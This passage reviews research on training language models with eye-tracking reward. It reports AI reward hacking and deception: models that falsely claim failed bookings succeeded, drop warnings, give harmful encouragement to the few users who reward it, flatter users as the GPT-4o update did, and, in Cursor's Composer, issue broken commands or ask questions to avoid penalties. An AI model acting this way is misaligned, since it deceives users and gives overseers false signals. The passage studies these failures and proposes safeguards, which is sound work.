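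Both studies used models that are now old, but later work has found the same tension. Jose (2025) found that in newer models that reason at length before they answer, reinforcement learning often makes the reasoning hard for people to follow while the final answer remains readable. A gaze recording of someone reading only the answer would not detect this difficulty.

### Telling a fault from a necessary difficulty

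Reading difficulty is a fault in the output if a writer could remove it without changing what the output does or leaving out anything the reader needs. For the leap-year code, a computer can check the first condition completely. The rule depends only on the remainder after dividing the year by 400, so two versions that agree for 400 consecutive years agree for all years. The correct double negative and the full rule agree on all 400, so the full rule saves the reader time with no loss. Replacing the full rule with `year % 4 == 0` would save more time, but it would change three of the 400 answers.

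Most programs have too many possible inputs to check them all, so programmers have to rely on tests. A rewrite can be easier to read because it drops a case that no test covers. Prose has no such tests, so somebody would have to list the claims and warnings in the original answer and confirm that the easier version still contains them.

A rewrite that behaves identically can still hide the difficult part in a helper function that the overseer never opens. To check for this, developers could ask readers of each version what the program does with the year 1900. If readers of the new version answer at least as well in less time, the old version was needlessly hard. If they answer worse, some of the effort of reading the old version was helping readers understand the program. These questions are necessary because, on the evidence so far, developers can't tell from readers' gaze who would answer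 correctly.

Reading difficulty can also come from the reader's inexperience. If experienced programmers read the full rule easily and only beginners slow down at `%`, there is nothing wrong with the code. A short explanation for the beginners would solve their problem without changing the program for everyone else.

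## What happens to text optimised for easy reading

Nobody seems to have trained a language model to reduce reading difficulty as measured by eye tracking. Galliamov and colleagues trained one with predicted gaze, but they rewarded it for matching human preferences. The most direct evidence comes from an experiment in which researchers steered a model as it wrote and then recorded people reading the result. Other researchers have trained models to use easy vocabulary or to please users, and their results give some idea of what training on gaze might do.

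### Steering a story by predicted reading time

Säuberli, Jepifanova and colleagues, who wrote *Controlling Reading Ease with Gaze-Guided Text Generation* (January 2026), combined two models. Llama 3.2, in its version with 3 billion parameters, writes a short story. At each step, a small GPT-2 model predicts the first-pass reading time for the eight most probable continuations, and the software ranks them by

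total score = log p + w × g

where p is the probability that Llama gives to the text so far, g is the sum of the predicted reading times for its words, and w is the gaze weight. A negative weight favours words that people read quickly, and a weight of 0 switches the prediction off.

Suppose the next word could be "runner-up", with a log probability of −1.0, or "second", with −1.6. On a scale where an average word gets 0, the prediction is 1.0 for "runner-up" and −0.5 for "second". At a weight of 0, "runner-up" ranks higher. At a weight of −2, "runner-up" scores −1.0 − 2.0 = −3.0 and "second" scores −1.6 + 1.0 = −0.6, so "second" ranks higher.

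The predictor was trained on recordings of 107 native English speakers reading model-written text. On texts outside its training data, it explained 35.5% of the variation in first-pass reading time, while word length and frequency alone explained 31.4%. It could therefore reward little besides short, common words. Säuberli and colleagues also tried go-past time, which includes re-reading, but the predictor was much less accurate on that measure.

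They generated stories from six prompts at weights of −2, 0 and +2. Twelve native speakers and twelve fluent non-native speakers each read six stories, two at each weight, in front of a laboratory eye tracker. The table shows how first-pass reading time per word differed from that for the stories at weight 0. The last two columns adjust for word length and for familiarity, meaning the share of native speakers who know the word.

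| Readers (average at weight 0) | Weight −2 | Weight +2 | −2, adjusted | +2, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native (90.1 ms) | −11.4 ms | +30.3 ms | −0.7 ms | −0.1 ms |
| Non-native (129.9 ms) | −13.4 ms | +47.7 ms | +0.1 ms | +8.1 ms |

The method worked. People spent 10 to 13% less time per word at −2 and about a third more at +2. Because the software ignored fixations shorter than 100 ms, the low averages must count skipped words as zero, so some of the time saved at −2 may come from words that people skipped.

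Word length and familiarity account for nearly all of the change. Only the extra 8.1 ms for non-native readers remained statistically significant after adjustment for both. The effect is still real, but the system achieved it by choosing different words, and there is no sign that it explained anything better.

Stories at lower weights tended to have shorter words, but also more words overall and longer sentences, which a human editor would have shortened. First-pass reading time depends mainly on the word itself, so the score barely penalises overlong sentences. Because of the extra words, people may not have finished the "easier" stories any sooner. If a story at −2 had about 15% more words than the original, native readers would have needed as long to read it.

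Readers rated the stories as harder at higher weights. Non-native readers found stories at a weight of +2 less natural, but ratings for interest hardly changed, and Säuberli and colleagues concluded that steering had not substantially affected quality. The predictor also remained reasonably accurate. Its predictions for single words had a correlation of 0.55 with native readers' reading times and 0.59 with non-native readers', compared with 0.60 on its original test data.

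At weights above +3 or below −3, the text sometimes became repetitive because the predicted reading times began to outweigh Llama's estimate of what made a plausible story. At −5, a story about a perpetual runner-up kept describing its heroine as "the one who" lost something. At +5, the story ran into a hyphenated word that never ended.

Nobody trained a policy in this experiment, but the score is closely related to one form of training. If a policy maximises its average reward minus β times its KL divergence from the original model, the best possible policy gives each text a probability proportional to

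p × exp(reward / β)

The logarithm of this is log p + reward/β, apart from a constant. With −g as the reward and β = 0.5, this ranks texts the same way as a gaze weight of −2, so a policy trained with that penalty would favour the same texts if it could find them. Säuberli and colleagues' search considered only eight continuations at each step, so it may have missed high-scoring texts that training would eventually reach.

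The experiment is less informative about omission, which critics fear most. An easy word has a negative value on the predictor's scale, so adding one can improve the score when the weight is negative, whereas a reward for short total reading time would favour leaving words out. A short story also contains no warnings or special cases that a reader would need.

### A policy trained to use easy words

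In *Right at My Level*, Jeong, Park and Yu (2026) trained a model with 4 billion parameters to rewrite Wikipedia articles, rewarding it for using words that language learners at a given level would know. This vocabulary reward is a fairly close substitute for a gaze reward, because Säuberli and colleagues' system also reduced reading times by using short, common words.

Two further rewards were for preserving meaning and for coherence. For the first, a model checked whether each original sentence and its rewritten version followed from each other. The pair scored 1 if both did and 0.5 if only one did. For the second, a larger language model scored coherence and penalised repetitive phrasing. The table compares the rewriting model before and after training, with all scores out of 100.

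| Language | Words at or below the target level | Meaning | Coherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 72.6 → 81.6 | 75.3 → 80.8 | 86.9 → 82.9 |
| Japanese | 53.9 → 76.0 | 65.4 → 80.6 | 88.7 → 83.1 |
| Korean | 55.2 → 70.4 | 75.7 → 87.1 | 89.1 → 84.4 |
| Chinese | 55.2 → 80.2 | 62.0 → 76.6 | 90.2 → 83.7 |

Vocabulary became much easier, but coherence fell by 4 to 6.5 points in every language. Jeong and colleagues consider some loss inevitable, because a text that stays close to the original also keeps its coherence. Scores for meaning improved, which is encouraging, but they appear to come from the measure the policy was trained on, and no language learners read the simplified texts.

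In one of their examples, the inventor of pigeon photography is "the German apothecary Julius Neubronner" in the original text and "a man named Julius Neubronner from Germany" in the version for beginners. The version for more advanced learners also leaves out his profession, although the prompt prohibited omissions. In principle, the meaning reward falls when this happens, since the new sentence follows from the old one but not the other way round, but half the credit remains. The untrained model may have dropped the word too. The omission hardly matters here, but in a text about medicines, the hard word could be the name of a dangerous side effect.

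### Training on users' reactions

The chatbot that Han and colleagues trained on heart emojis said goodbye more often, became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks. The researchers had expected length, but not goodbyes, to be a shortcut to higher reward, so they had made sure beforehand that their reward model had little preference for length. As a result, the chatbot's answers didn't become noticeably longer or shorter.

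The result is relevant to gaze because smooth reading, like a heart reaction, often accompanies a good answer without making it good. A gaze reward would start with a weaker connection to what users want, because a heart is a deliberate sign of approval and a short fixation isn't.

OpenAI had a similar problem in April 2025, when an updated version of GPT-4o started flattering users, endorsing their doubts and encouraging impulsive decisions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing its release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together with other changes, this weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. Since the update also changed how the model used memory and recent data, it is unclear how much of the problem came from the ratings.

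The warning about mixing rewards also applies to gaze, because even a useful extra signal reduces the relative influence of the others, and developers may not know what problems those were preventing. OpenAI's earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback, and gaze is very short-term feedback. It is less certain that a gaze reward would produce flattery. People read predictable words faster, so an answer that confirms what they already believe might be easier to read, but nobody has tested this.

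*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) found much worse behaviour in Llama 3 8B after repeated training on approval from simulated users, played by other language models. The model learned to claim that failed bookings had succeeded. It also learned to leave out the negative consequences when users were unsure about doing something harmful, such as starting to smoke.

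The model also learned to tell users apart. In conversations modelled on therapy, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement, and the model learned to give it to them while treating nearly everyone else properly. A policy trained on gaze might similarly give full explanations to readers who check everything and leave out the difficult parts for those who skim. It would need some information about the reader, such as earlier messages.

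These results show that a model can learn such strategies, but they do not show how often the strategies would arise with real people. Williams and colleagues admit that parts of their setup are unrealistic. In the smoking example, simulated users who took the harmful advice had a good experience and then rated the assistant more highly. A gaze reward would also favour omitting the warning, simply because a missing warning takes no time to read.

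The closest case to an overseer reading code comes from Cursor, which makes programming tools. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes training a coding model on how programmers respond to its work. In a live test, one version's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often than its predecessor's, and users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied replies.

Composer also learned to exploit flaws in its reward. Cursor had been discarding examples with invalid commands, so the model learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it started asking questions instead of making risky edits, because it received no penalty for code it didn't write. A gaze reward that covered only the code on the screen would create the same incentive to postpone anything difficult.

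### Making reading look easier without explaining better

A policy could also change the layout. Schneps, Thomson and colleagues (2013), in *Shorter Lines Facilitate Reading in Those Who Struggle*, recorded the eye movements of 27 students with reading difficulties as they read passages on an iPad or on the much smaller iPod Touch. The letters appeared the same size on both, but the lines were shorter on the iPod. Students read 27% faster on the iPod, with 11% fewer fixations and less than half as many re-reading movements.

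The short lines probably did help these students. But changing the layout alone had a larger effect than Säuberli and colleagues got by changing the words. The small screen also split each passage into twelve pages, which made it harder to look back at earlier sentences. A chatbot that showed its answers in small pieces could reduce re-reading in the same way, whether or not its readers understood them.

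Readers would lose something if they re-read less, because re-reading often repairs a misunderstanding. Sturt and Kwon (2018), in *Processing Information During Regressions*, had 60 people read sentences such as "There was an old house that John had ridden". In some trials, the software changed "house" to "horse" just as the reader reached "ridden". People who looked back found a sentence that now made sense, and they recovered faster than when "house" stayed on the screen. Sturt and Kwon also describe an experiment by Schotter and colleagues in which each word disappeared behind a row of x's once the reader had moved on. Comprehension fell, even for sentences that weren't confusing.

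People who often look back at earlier text aren't necessarily struggling. *Regressive Saccades During Reading* describes a study in which Hyönä and colleagues sorted competent readers into four groups by their eye movements. Only one group re-read frequently, and its members seem to have written the best summaries.

Deleting text is the crudest way to raise a readability score. *RLDE* (2026) trains a model to edit documents and rewards it for higher scores on a readability formula. The paper warns that a model could raise its score this way, so the reward also penalises lost meaning and changes in length.

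The table separates what researchers have observed from what is still inference about a gaze reward.

| Change | Observed | Inferred for gaze |
|---|---|---|
| Shorter, more common words | Säuberli and colleagues reduced real reading times this way | A trained policy would do the same |
| Dropped warnings | Models did this for simulated users' approval | They would also do it to shorten reading |
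| Less content | A fact is missing from a text by Jeong and colleagues | Training would remove things readers need |
| Layout that discourages re-reading | Schneps and colleagues found far fewer re-reading movements with short lines on small pages | A policy would learn to control layout |
| Postponing difficult work | Composer asked questions instead of editing | It would do so to avoid slow reading |

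### Readers who know that their gaze counts

Readers may also change their behaviour once they know how a company uses the recordings. Han and colleagues describe user feedback as "occasionally adversarial", and Williams and colleagues mention users who rate answers strategically to encourage harmful behaviour. No study has tested whether people manipulate their gaze in similar ways.

Readers could deliberately influence an eye-tracking signal, because people can easily choose where to look. In the experiment by Schneps and colleagues, students turned the page by looking at a black square above the screen. A programmer reviewing code could just as easily stare at one line for ten seconds.

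Whether she looks for more or less time would depend on her incentives. If every pause leads to a question about the line, she might learn to keep her eyes moving. If she believes her employer takes long looks as a sign of diligence, she might linger on code she has already understood. Researchers could estimate the effect by telling only a random half of a group that their gaze will influence the model. Keeping the purpose secret from everyone would prevent the effect, but people can't properly consent to a recording if they don't know what it's for.

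### Safeguards

Limiting how far the policy may drift from the original model is the easiest safeguard to add. It works best against text that the original model would almost never write, such as the endless hyphenated word. It works much less well against omissions, which are common in ordinary text. If the original model leaves out a certain warning in one answer out of ten, a policy that always leaves it out adds ln 10 = 2.3 to the KL divergence. That is about as much as picking the best of 26 answers, which is not a large shift. Han and colleagues used a KL penalty, but the rise in the share of replies containing "bye", from 0.72% to 2.8%, adds less than 0.02 to the divergence. A stricter limit would also prevent more of the useful changes. In the overoptimisation experiments by Gao and colleagues, a KL penalty was no better than stopping training early.

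Recording new readers is more useful if developers also measure what happens after the reading. Cursor collects new data for every version of its model and can release a version every five hours, so the model trains on reactions to its own recent work. Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make it harder for a model to get away with cheating, because they are trying to get something done. But the team discovered that the model was asking too many questions by monitoring how often it edited code. New gaze recordings alone might not have revealed the problem, since a short question is easy to read.

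Separate tests of comprehension and correctness address the problem more directly, but they have to be hard enough. Säuberli and colleagues asked one question after each story to check that people were paying attention, and 94.4% of the answers were correct. There were only about eight mistakes in the whole experiment, too few to show whether understanding differed between the three weights. Schneps and colleagues found no loss of comprehension, but more than 90% of the students' recall scores were at the maximum. Both tests could have missed a moderate loss of understanding.

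The tests also have to measure the right fault. The GPT-4o update generally did well in OpenAI's evaluations, but none of those used to approve releases measured sycophancy. Some expert testers felt something was slightly off, and the company released the update anyway because users in a small trial liked it. Williams and colleagues likewise found that their most harmful models often scored about as well as the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity. For a gaze reward, the equivalent would be to test readers on the warnings and exceptions that an easier answer might have left out.

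Filtering the training data with such tests can have side effects. When Williams and colleagues had another model remove harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped falsely claiming that bookings had succeeded, but learned to talk users out of booking instead. A filter that only checks whether a warning is present might similarly teach a policy to put the warning in a long paragraph that people skip. In the same study, mixing in ordinary safety data did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, even when it made up three quarters of the training data.

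If gaze isn't part of the reward, the policy has no direct incentive to manipulate it. On present evidence, leaving it out does little harm, because Chang and colleagues' models improved less with gaze and mouse data than with mouse data alone. Gaze recordings can still be useful for checking new versions of a model. Han and colleagues compared their reward model's average scores for ten versions of a chatbot with the change in how often users gave each one a heart, and found a correlation of 0.95. None of those versions had been trained directly to attract hearts, so the reward model was a good measure of users' reactions when it wasn't the training target.

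Gaze may not work as well, because predicting hearts is easier than predicting understanding. Developers could treat any large change in reading time as a reason to investigate, rather than choosing the version that people read fastest. If programmers spend half as long on the code from a new version, developers could test whether the programmers still catch planted bugs.
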